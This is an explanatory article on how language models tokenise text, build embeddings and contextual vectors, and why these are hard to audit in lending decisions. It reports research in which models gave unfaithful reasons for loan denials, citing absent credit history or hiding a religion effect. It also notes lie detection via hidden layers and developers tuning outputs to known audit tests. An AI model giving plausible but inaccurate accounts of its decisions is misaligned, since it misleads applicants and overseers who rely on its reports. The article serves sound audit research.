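# Token embeddings in large language models and why their contextual representations are hard to audit

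## What an audit of a language model would have to show

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits the text it receives into tokens (words, parts of words or symbols) and looks up a list of numbers, the token embedding, for each one. It then recalculates each list many times, so that its numbers depend on the preceding words as well as on the token itself. The recalculated lists are usually called contextual representations. They contain the information the model has extracted from the text so far, so they are an obvious place to look when checking how the model produced an answer.

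That need arises wherever the answer affects a person. *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (PYMNTS, 2026), a financial trade press article, reports that banks already let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. A borrower, a regulator or the bank may want to know the basis for a particular decision, and an audit is one established way to find out.

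### How a language model computes

A language model generates text by next-token prediction. Given the words "The applicant's monthly income is", the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate rule picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The rule may always pick the most probable token (greedy decoding, or "temperature 0"), or it may draw one at random according to the probabilities. The model writes a paragraph of reasons for refusing a loan in the same way.

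The calculation uses two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, which then stay fixed while the model is in use. Large models have billions or even trillions of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, developers start with random weights, and after each attempt at predicting the next word, an algorithm adjusts them to make the correct word slightly more likely. This cycle repeats trillions of times, and no one chooses any weight for a purpose. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular text, so two different loan applications produce different activations from the same weights.

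Most of these numbers come in vectors. A vector is an ordered list of numbers, and a list of two can mark a point on graph paper, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A language model's vectors typically have thousands of entries, which nobody can draw, but the arithmetic is the same. The dot product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ

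Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both arrows, so that only their directions count:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|), where |a| = √(a · a)

The vectors a = (3, 4), b = (4, 3) and c = (−4, 3) each have length 5. The dot product of a and b is 12 + 12 = 24, and their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96, so they point in nearly the same direction. The dot product of a and c is −12 + 12 = 0, so they are at a right angle. Doubling a to (6, 8) doubles its dot product with b to 48 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Both measures describe how two vectors relate, without giving a meaning to their individual entries.

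A model computes in layers, often dozens of them. Each layer takes in one vector per token, forms dot products between those vectors and rows of weights, passes some of the results through simple nonlinear functions, and adds the outcome to a running vector called the residual stream. Attention, one of the operations in a layer, also brings in information from earlier positions. After the last layer, the model computes dot products with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into next-token probabilities. The nonlinear functions matter to an auditor because if layers contained only fixed weighted sums, the whole stack would reduce to a single weighted sum, and each input would have a constant effect that anyone could look up.

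### What counts as an audit

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Independence requires assessors who are operationally separate from the team that built the system, although they may work for the same company. The target must be a specific system, such as the model a given lender uses, rather than language models in general. Expectations can be as loose as a set of principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. Accountability means that the result should inform a consequential judgement, and Birhane and colleagues do not count many academic fairness studies as audits because they lack that link. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) uses Bovens's notion of accountability, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum (for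 a lender, the regulator) that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

An explanation of this kind needs evidence. *AuditMAI* (2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for answering concrete audit questions, so whether a system is auditable depends on what the auditor asks. Three questions come up repeatedly with automated decisions:

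- What information did the system use? An auditor may want to know, for instance, whether an applicant's neighbourhood affected the result.
- Which steps led from that information to the output? The neighbourhood might have lowered an estimate of the property's value, or it might have acted by some other route.
- Would the same steps occur on other inputs, such as the next applicant's file or a longer version of this one?

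Evidence that answers one question about a model can leave others open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research into the internal workings of neural networks, separates work on why a model made a particular decision from work on how it solves a general class of problems. One of the review's tests for understanding is whether someone who knows a network's mechanisms can predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. An explanation of a single past decision may not be enough to make such predictions.

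### One loan application, two programs

Lenders have used statistical credit scoring since the late 1950s. According to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), a model builder collects records of past loans, including a substantial number of defaults (1,500 by a traditional rule of thumb), and derives candidate variables from them. The builder keeps only the best predictors of repayment and gives each a statistical weight. The resulting program turns a new application into one numerical score, in which weakness in one area can offset strength in another. Applicants with the same data always receive the same score.

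Suppose that a lender's program has four characteristics and a pass mark of 150 points, and that an applicant scores as follows.

| Characteristic | Applicant's value | Points | Average points of applicants who narrowly pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 48% | 15 | 40 |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 80% | 45 | 42 |
| Late payments in two years | 1 | 30 | 48 |
| Years at current address | 6 | 25 | 22 |
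| Total | | 115 | 152 |

The program denies the loan. It added only the points for these four characteristics, which total 115. The same table of points applies to every applicant, and it shows that a debt-to-income ratio worth 50 points would have changed the outcome by bringing the total to 150. If the lender logs the inputs, the program version and the score, an auditor can run the case again and should get 115.

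The lender can also use the table to find the reasons for the denial. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, publishes the official commentary on Regulation B, a rule on credit applications. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". One acceptable method is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Here those are the debt-to-income ratio, 25 points short, and late payments, 18 points short. The program could still be unfair, since a variable such as years at an address could stand in for a characteristic that the law protects. But an auditor who suspects this knows which variable to examine.

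*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available language models of 7 to 8 billion weights on real US mortgage applications. The prompt gave the size, purpose and type of the loan, the applicant's income, and the same two ratios as the table above. It also gave the relative income and minority population share of the census tract, a small statistical neighbourhood. The model had to return "approve" or "deny" and, for a denial, one or more of nine standard reason codes.

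The language model's input resembles the scoring program's. But the model converts the named fields into tokens and then vectors, and after that no variable has the fixed meaning "debt-to-income ratio" and no table assigns points to that ratio.

Exact replay is possible under some conditions. Agarwal and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware with greedy decoding, so a given prompt always produced the same output. A lender that rents a model has less control, because the provider can change it. Even a methodologically sound audit can therefore stop being accurate, as *Auditing a Moving Target* points out. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses part of this problem by proposing a tamper-evident ledger of events from fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), deployment and monitoring. The ledger could help establish which model was in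 use and how it came to be used. Neither the ledger nor an exact replay would show what the numbers computed between the prompt and the output mean.

Without those meanings, an auditor can still vary the input. Agarwal and colleagues submitted 8,373 applications twice, once with data from the actual tract, where minority residents were concentrated, and once with data from a mostly White tract in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income. Under the basic prompt, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the New York applications from mostly Hispanic tracts, and 34.0% of the same applications with the White tract's data. This is strong evidence of what information the model used in this setting, but much weaker evidence of how it used that information. It is uncertain whether the result extends to other settings, because the prompts lacked credit scores and savings, which may have pushed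 the models to rely more on the neighbourhood, and the models had been trained on a different prompt format.

### Faithful and plausible reasons

A language model can also give reasons for its decision, but those reasons may not describe the steps that produced it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper considers a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation and assumes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In lending, an applicant who pays down debt because of an unfaithful explanation may be refused again.

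The scoring program's reasons are faithful because they come from the points that decided the case, but the reason codes in the mortgage experiment are not guaranteed to be. The prompt contained no credit history, yet Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, still gave it as a reason for denial. Among pairs in which both versions were denied, Agarwal and colleagues found that the model cited credit history in 52.6% of cases for mostly Black tracts in Georgia and in 45.9% for the matched White tracts.

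Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for the opposite fault, an influence missing from the stated reasons. They gave seven models the role of loan officer and compared pairs of synthetic applications that differed in one attribute. They flagged an attribute if changing it flipped decisions significantly more often in one direction than in the other and the model's written reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. For Claude Sonnet 4, religious affiliation met both conditions. Across 2,500 applications, those that stated a minority religion were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, and the reasoning cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped cases. In one pair with identical finances, the model gave two explanations that would each look reasonable to a loan officer who saw only that one. It treated the debt-to-income ratio as an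 insurmountable concern when it rejected one version, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the other.

Asking people to rate explanations does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model's process because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human judgement measures plausibility. A person who could already tell whether an explanation matched that process would not need the explanation. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the words that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these tests rest on different assumptions, that their results can vary across tasks and models, and that validating faithfulness remains an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because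 any explanation simplifies the process and so loses some information.

### What the auditor can see

Both loan experiments were black-box audits, meaning that the researchers drew their conclusions from inputs and outputs alone. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes three other kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or selected activations. White-box access gives the auditor the whole system, including weights and activations, and allows them to retrain the model. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

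Researchers disagree about how much of this an auditor needs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since it yields concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that there are too many possible inputs to test, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying fault. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured the value of each added level of access, from the reply text to token probabilities and then through the layers from the output inward. The value depended on the task. Access to a hidden layer was crucial for detecting lies by large language models, but additional queries and computing power mattered more for estimating a fairness gap in small classifiers.

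Companies keep the weights of many models private, which limits what outsiders can check. Anyone who holds the weights can record every activation for any prompt, and the operations are just multiplication, addition and a few standard functions. Quanta Magazine compares this access to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on every neuron, and adds that the numbers still "don't add up to an explanation". A lender with its own copy of the model could print every number between the application and the word "deny", but no row would be labelled "debt-to-income ratio" or "neighbourhood". The difficulty is working out which numbers, alone or in combination, stand for those things, and whether the decision depended on them.

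## How text becomes tokens and tokens become vectors

A separate program, the tokeniser, converts the text into a list of token numbers, which the model uses to look up a starting vector for each token. An auditor who has the tokeniser and the weights can repeat both steps exactly, and can examine the vectors before anyone submits a prompt.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted from a data-compression algorithm. Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words badly. BPE avoids this problem by building rare words from frequent fragments. It starts with single characters, counts every adjacent pair in a collection of text, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and repeats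 until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size.

Suppose the collection contains "low" five times, "lower" three times and "lowest" twice. The starting vocabulary is the letters l, o, w, e, r, s and t. If two pairs are equally frequent, we choose the one that comes first in the word.

| Merge | Pair joined | Count | The three words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l + o | 10 | lo·w, lo·w·e·r, lo·w·e·s·t |
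| 2 | lo + w | 10 | low, low·e·r, low·e·s·t |
| 3 | low + e | 5 | low, lowe·r, lowe·s·t |
| 4 | lowe + r | 3 | low, lower, lowe·s·t |
| 5 | lowe + s | 2 | low, lower, lowes·t |
| 6 | lowes + t | 2 | low, lower, lowest |

The vocabulary now has 13 tokens. If we number them from 0 in the order they were added, "l" is 0, "s" is 5, "low" is 8, "lower" is 10 and "lowest" is 12. To tokenise a new word, the program splits it into letters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "slower" becomes "s" and "lower", or [5, 10]. The word "sower" has no "l", so none of the merges applies and it remains five letters, [5, 1, 2, 3, 4].

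These splits follow frequency rather than grammar. The meaningless fragment "lowe" entered the vocabulary because "low" often came before "e". But in a toy example from Sennrich and colleagues that uses a different collection of words (low, lowest, newer and wider), the unseen word "lower" becomes "low" and "er", much as a linguist might divide it.

### Spelling, spacing and language

Tokenisers for large language models usually start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that they can encode any character. Many also treat the space before a word as part of the token. As a result, "loan", "Loan" and "loan" with a space in front can be three tokens with different numbers, and the numbers don't indicate that they are the same word.

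A single space can change a model's answer by changing the tokens it receives. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) describes a model that correctly described an icon library when it received the name "fort awesome" as ordinary tokens. When the name was written as "fortawesome", which has its own token, the model described a game about building forts.

How a word is split also depends on its language, because BPE learns its merges from a particular collection of text. A language that is rare in that collection gets few merges, so its words break into many short tokens, some of which may hold only part of a character. The original method also has difficulty with languages that do not put spaces between words, such as Chinese, according to *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* (2020). In a loan application, one applicant's surname might be a single token and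 another's might be five. An auditor can find this difference with the tokeniser alone, but needs the model to find out whether it affects a decision.

### The embedding table

The model stores its starting vectors in the embedding table, a matrix E with V rows and d columns. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and d is the number of entries in each vector. Mathematically, a lookup multiplies the table by a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else:

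x = oE

Take a table of three tokens and two dimensions, with the rows (0.2, 0.7) for "low", (0.3, 0.9) for "lower" and (0.1, 1.1) for "lowest". The one-hot vector for "lower" is (0, 1, 0), and the product is

0 × (0.2, 0.7) + 1 × (0.3, 0.9) + 0 × (0.1, 1.1) = (0.3, 0.9).

The multiplication picks out one row and discards the rest, so in practice the program simply reads that row.

Real tables are much larger. The table in Llama 3 8B has 128,256 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, so it contains 128,256 × 4,096 = 525,336,576 numbers, or about 6.5% of the model's 8 billion weights. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) lists the same token count and number of dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the mortgage experiment.

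Training sets these numbers along with all the other weights, and through the lookup each training step adjusts only the rows of tokens in the current text. If "loan" and "mortgage" keep appearing in similar sentences, their rows receive similar adjustments and tend to move closer together. If a model has a separate table for its output, the input-table row of a token absent from the text can change only through weight decay, as Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Weight decay is a routine shrinking of weights that many developers apply during training.

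### From the last vector back to a token

The stored vectors that produce the next-token scores after the last layer make up the unembedding matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation. If h is the final vector at the last position and uᵢ is the unembedding vector of token i, the token's score (its logit) and its probability are

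zᵢ = h · uᵢ  and  pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The second formula is the softmax, which makes all scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. With h = (1, 2), a vector of (1, 1) for "deny" gives a score of 3, and (2, 0) for "approve" gives 2. If these were the only two tokens, "deny" would have a probability of e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. Lenses reuse this matrix to translate a vector from an earlier layer into tokens.

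Some models use a single matrix for both the lookup and the output, which is called weight tying. Tying saves the largest share of weights in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the two matrices make up over 73% of the weights in the 70-million-weight Pythia model, but only about 9% in the 2.8-billion-weight one. The Qwen3 family ties the matrices in models with up to 4 billion weights and keeps them separate in models with 8 billion or more. Llama 3 keeps them separate, while *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 among the models that tie them.

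An auditor needs to know whether a model uses one shared matrix or two separate ones, because the input and output matrices do different jobs. In models with separate matrices, *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that a token's input and output vectors are largely at right angles, so two tokens that are close together in one matrix need not be close in the other. A shared matrix has to do both jobs, but it resembles a separate output matrix more than a separate input matrix. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the model OLMo-1B, after fitting the best linear map between their matrices. The tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output vectors and 0.53 with its input vectors. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but the same pattern appeared in another pair of models. This seems to happen because the output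 side produces much larger adjustments early in training, since amplifying the adjustments from the input side reduced the bias towards output.

### What the geometry reveals

Word2vec, a toolkit released in 2013 by a team led by Tomas Mikolov, popularized the idea that directions between word vectors could carry meaning. It learned one vector per word by predicting which words occur near each other. Arithmetic on these vectors could solve analogies. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was near the vector for "queen". The offset between two words that differ only in gender was roughly the same from pair to pair. The method also reproduced stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2016 that vectors trained on Google News completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

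The embedding table of a large language model is organized less neatly by meaning. Its entries include word fragments and punctuation, and the starting vectors do not have to encode a word's whole meaning because many layers of computation follow the lookup. Hu examined the tables of six open models with 7 to 21 billion weights, linking two tokens whenever their cosine similarity exceeded a threshold. The threshold differed by model and left the average token with about two links.

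Much of the resulting network reflects typography. In every model, at least 99 of the 100 tokens with the most links contained no letter or digit, such as closing brackets and semicolons combined with line breaks. Between 26% and 42% of the links joined tokens that differed only in capitalisation or surrounding spaces, such as the variants of "loan" above. The networks also had far more separate clusters than networks built from random vectors with the same overall statistics, so training had created some structure, but Hu could not establish what the clusters encode, apart from those made up of spelling variants.

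Closeness in the table is also a weak predictor of what the model will write. For five of the six models, consecutive tokens in generated text were linked less often than consecutive tokens in a shuffled version of the same text. Hu then slightly rotated every input vector of Qwen3-8B in a way that removed 92% of the links. A random rotation of the same size removed only 9%, yet on the two prompts tested, the repetitiveness of the text and several other measures were indistinguishable between the two rotations. Two prompts are a small test, but the result suggests that the network of links should not be read as a diagram of the model's reasoning.

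The table also reveals little about later training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is Llama-3.1-8B trained further on another model's written reasoning. In one run of 2,048 tokens, the original fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens, while the retrained version used 311. An auditor who compared only the tables would miss this difference, because the retrained model's input vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.988 with the originals.

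### Tokens that training rarely reached

The table is more informative about tokens that rarely appeared in training. In the toy example, "lowe" and "lowes" remain in the vocabulary after the sixth merge but no longer occur in the tokenised text, so a model trained on that text would never learn how to use them. Real tokenisers leave similar fragments in their vocabularies. Developers also often build the tokeniser from different text than they use to train the model, so a string frequent enough to get its own token may almost never appear in the training text.

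Land and Bartolo developed a way to find such tokens from a model's weights. In models with separate matrices, they look for input vectors that are unusually short, because weight decay has shrunk them or because they never grew from small starting values. In models with a shared matrix, they look for vectors that point in nearly the same direction as those of known unused tokens. They then prompt the model to repeat each suspicious token and count the token as confirmed if its probability stays below 1%. In Llama 3 8B, they confirmed 556 of 2,540 candidates.

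The method can be checked on OLMo because the model's training data is public. The length of a token's vector closely tracked how often the token had appeared in training. When Land and Bartolo prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 failed. Of those, 175 were among the 993 that had looked most suspicious from the weights alone, which predict few other properties of a model this well.

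These tokens caused odd behaviour in well-known products. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reported that when GPT-4 was told to repeat that string with its leading space, it treated it as "jndl" or "JDL". The token probably came from the name of a prolific Reddit user. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, studied GPT-5, whose weights are private, by using the published weights of gpt-oss, which has the same tokeniser. About 936 tokens in the gpt-oss table had very short vectors, which suggests that they never occurred in its training. Finke also found that when GPT-5 was asked to repeat a particular Abkhaz word, it gave a Malayalam word instead.

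In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one task. For Llama-3.1-8B this came to 22,026 tokens, compared with 556 in Land and Bartolo's study of its predecessor, but the two figures measure different things, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. When Tang and colleagues fed in the same characters as a different sequence of tokens, without changing any weights, 85% of the failing tokens passed. For an auditor, this means that a company name or database code in a loan file could cause an error that disappears when someone retypes the name or code with a space.

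A model's output side can also reveal information about its training data. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, split the unembedding matrices of three models into their main directions and listed the tokens that scored highest along each. The resulting groups gave clues to the composition of the training data, and the analysis did not require running the models.

### Testing the table for bias

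Because each token has one fixed vector in the embedding table, an auditor can measure how close two words are once, and the result will hold for every text. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) turned this measurement into a statistical test for stereotypes in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. The journal version appeared in 2017 as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) is based on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how quickly people pair two concepts. WEAT uses cosine similarity instead of reaction times.

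The test needs two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a single word w is

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B.

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y.

Suppose X contains two male names, Y contains two female names, A contains words about careers, B contains words about family, and the vectors give these invented values.

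| Name | Average cosine with career words | Average cosine with family words | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Paul | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Amy | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Lisa | 0.25 | 0.45 | −0.20 |

The male names average 0.15 and the female names −0.15, a difference of 0.30. The standard deviation of the four values of s is 0.158, so d = 0.30 / 0.158 ≈ 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. To see whether chance could explain this, the test regroups the names in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four names allow only six groupings, including the original, so the probability cannot fall below 1 in 6, and a serious test needs more words.

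Using eight names of each gender and vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for the link between male names and careers. European American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, with an effect size of 1.41. The vectors also contained accurate information about occupations. A related measure of how strongly an occupation's vector was associated with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in that occupation. The vectors reflected regularities in the text, whether these came from prejudice or from employment statistics.

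One practical problem with applying WEAT to a language model's embedding table is that names the tokeniser splits have no single vector to test. The result also depends on the choice of words, and *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Researchers have adapted the test to contextual vectors, but this brings further complications.

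A more basic objection is that biased word vectors don't necessarily produce biased decisions. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this on hundreds of models in English and Spanish. They increased or reduced the bias in word vectors, then used the vectors in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. In most conditions, the WEAT score was uncorrelated or negatively correlated with unequal performance across groups.

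Those systems were much simpler than a current language model, but *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) found a similar gap in eight recent models, using prompts rather than vectors. When forced to guess the social status of Chilean surnames, seven of the eight models assigned a significantly higher probability of high status to elite surnames than to common ones. The models then scored otherwise identical profiles for purposes such as hiring and legal aid. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was practically zero by a limit set in advance, and the results for the other three were imprecise or borderline. Eight models are too few to rule out a link between association and decisions, but the study shows that a strong association can coexist with nearly equal treatment.

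However, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that mismatched metrics may explain some of the earlier negative results. It used the same metrics for a model's associations and its behaviour, and found that biases from pre-training can carry over to later tasks. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) adds that the early studies mostly concerned static word vectors and tasks quite unlike automated decisions. A high WEAT score therefore gives a lender reason to test a model's decisions, though a low score does not justify skipping the test. Agarwal and colleagues measured the outcome directly by swapping the census tract in the mortgage applications.

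### What the table leaves out

A lookup depends only on the token number, which makes the table easy to audit but also limits what an audit can establish. The token "bank" has the same starting vector in "the bank refused the loan" and "the river bank flooded", so no measurement of the table can show which meaning the model used in a particular sentence.

The same applies to the facts of a case. "The bank owes the applicant" and "The applicant owes the bank" consist of the same tokens, so the model retrieves the same five vectors for both. The vectors differ only in their order, which the table does not record.

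## How context changes a token's vector layer by layer

The lookup gives "bank" the same vector in every text, so any distinction between a river bank and a lender has to come from later layers. ELMo and BERT, two models from 2018, established the use of context-dependent vectors. As Ethayarajh (2019) explains in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, ELMo takes its vectors from a two-layer recurrent network that processes a sentence word by word in both directions. BERT also uses the words on both sides, but its architecture is a transformer, like that of almost all current large language models. Models that generate text, such as GPT-2 and Llama, are "decoder-only" transformers, in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

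### The residual stream

Each layer of a decoder-only transformer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the update for either block in a Llama-style model as

h_new = h + F(RMSNorm(h)), where RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / |h|.

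Here h is the running vector at one position, d is its number of entries and F is the block's calculation. The normalisation gives every vector the same length before the block uses it, but the block adds its output to the unscaled vector. Llama 3 8B has 64 blocks, so the final vector at a position is the token's starting vector plus 64 additions.

An auditor can therefore record each addition separately. Ferrando and colleagues show that the score for a token such as "deny" splits into one term per addition if the final normalisation is treated as a fixed scaling. These terms are harder to interpret than to calculate, because each block's input already contains everything the earlier blocks added, and a later block can cancel what an earlier one contributed.

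### Queries, keys and values

The attention block multiplies the normalised vector at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The dot product of one position's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them, and the value determines what that information is. For position i, the weight on position j and the resulting output are

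aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ)  and  outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ.

The softmax makes the weights add up to 1, as it does for next-token probabilities. Dividing by the square root of dₖ, the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with that number. A fourth matrix converts the output back to the width of the residual stream.

Each layer has several attention heads, which carry out this calculation in parallel with different matrices. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it computes about 512 million attention weights for a loan file of 1,000 tokens.

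In a two-dimensional example, "bank" is (1, 1), "river" is (0, 2) and "money" is (2, 0), where the first entry stands for finance and the second for water. For simplicity, all the matrices are identity matrices, which leave a vector unchanged, and there is no normalisation. Each token's query, key and value are therefore the same as its vector.

| Step at the position of "bank" | "river bank" | "money bank" |
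|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Score with the first word | (1, 1) · (0, 2) = 2 | (1, 1) · (2, 0) = 2 |
| Score with "bank" itself | 2 | 2 |
| Attention weights | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Weighted sum of the values | (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| New vector | (1.5, 2.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |

Dividing the scores by √2 would leave them equal, so the weights would not change. The vector for "bank" now leans towards water in one phrase and towards finance in the other. This difference comes from the value vectors, so someone who looked only at the attention weights, which are identical in the two phrases, would miss it.

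### The feed-forward block

The feed-forward block then changes each vector without any further exchange between positions. In its basic form it calculates

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out,

where g is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Each column of W_in works as a pattern detector, and the corresponding row of W_out is the vector that the block adds when the detector responds. Researchers call one such pair a neuron.

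Suppose the toy model has one neuron, with input weights (−1, 1), output weights (0, 1), and a function g that replaces negative numbers with zero. For "river bank", the dot product is −1.5 + 2.5 = 1, so the neuron adds (0, 1) and the vector becomes (1.5, 3.5). For "money bank", the dot product is −1, so the neuron adds nothing and the vector stays at (2.5, 1.5). The two vectors for "bank" started out identical, but their cosine similarity is 0.88 after the attention block and 0.81 after the feed-forward block.

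Real blocks are much wider, and Llama models use a smoother function that multiplies two projections of the input together.

### How the model encodes word order

Attention computes a weighted sum, which does not depend on the order of its terms, so on its own it distinguishes poorly between "The bank owes the applicant" and "The applicant owes the bank". GPT-2 and BERT therefore add a learned vector for each position to the token's starting vector. Llama models instead use rotary position embedding, which rotates the queries and keys.

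The method splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats every pair as an arrow on graph paper, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to its position in the text. If R(α) is a rotation by the angle α, the score between a query at position m and a key at position n is

(R(mθ) q) · (R(nθ) k) = q · R((n − m)θ) k.

The right-hand side depends on the distance between the two positions, not on where they are in the text. For example, with q = k = (1, 0) and θ = 30°, the score is 1 at the same position, 0.5 two tokens apart and 0 three tokens apart. Each pair of entries has its own θ, and pairs with a larger θ are sensitive to smaller differences in distance. The model does not rotate value vectors, so word order affects the residual stream only through the attention weights.

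### What the causal mask hides

During training, a language model predicts the next token at every position in a text at once. If attention at one position included later positions, the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it. The causal mask prevents this by adding −∞ to the attention score of every later position before the softmax, which makes the weights of those positions exactly zero.

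As a result, the vector at "bank" in "the bank of the river" never receives anything from "river". In the toy model, if we ignore the small words, "bank" can draw only on itself, so its new vector is (1, 1) + (1, 1) = (2, 2), which is evenly balanced between finance and water. "River" can draw on both words. Its scores are 2 for "bank" and 4 for itself. After division by √2, these give weights of about 0.20 and 0.80, and a new vector of (0.20, 3.80). "River" is the first position where the model has the information to tell which kind of bank the phrase is about, so any record of the answer has to be at that position or a later one.

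Research on real models has found the same displacement. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work that located facts about the Space Needle mainly at "le", the last token of the name. The model could not have stored them at "Space", because the next word might have been "Jam" or "Station".

This limits what an auditor can learn from the vector at a given word. Suppose a loan file gives an applicant's income and notes two pages later that the figure includes a one-off bonus. In every layer, the vectors at the income figure are the same with or without the note, and only vectors from the note onwards can reflect the correction. Because the vectors at earlier positions never change, a program can store the keys and values for those positions (the KV cache) and reuse them for each new token.

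### When a position stops standing for its token

At the embedding lookup, the vector at a position represents the token there. This interpretation becomes less reliable in deeper layers.

The earliest change affects words that the tokeniser has split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split common words that have their own token into two pieces, then compared the late-layer vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. When Llama 2 7B processed "advanced" as "ad" plus "vanced", it predicted plausible next words such as "technology". After "advance" plus "d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" had started a new word. The most probable next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time among the fifth of split words whose vectors were closest to those of the intact words, and 24% of the time among the fifth whose vectors were furthest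 away.

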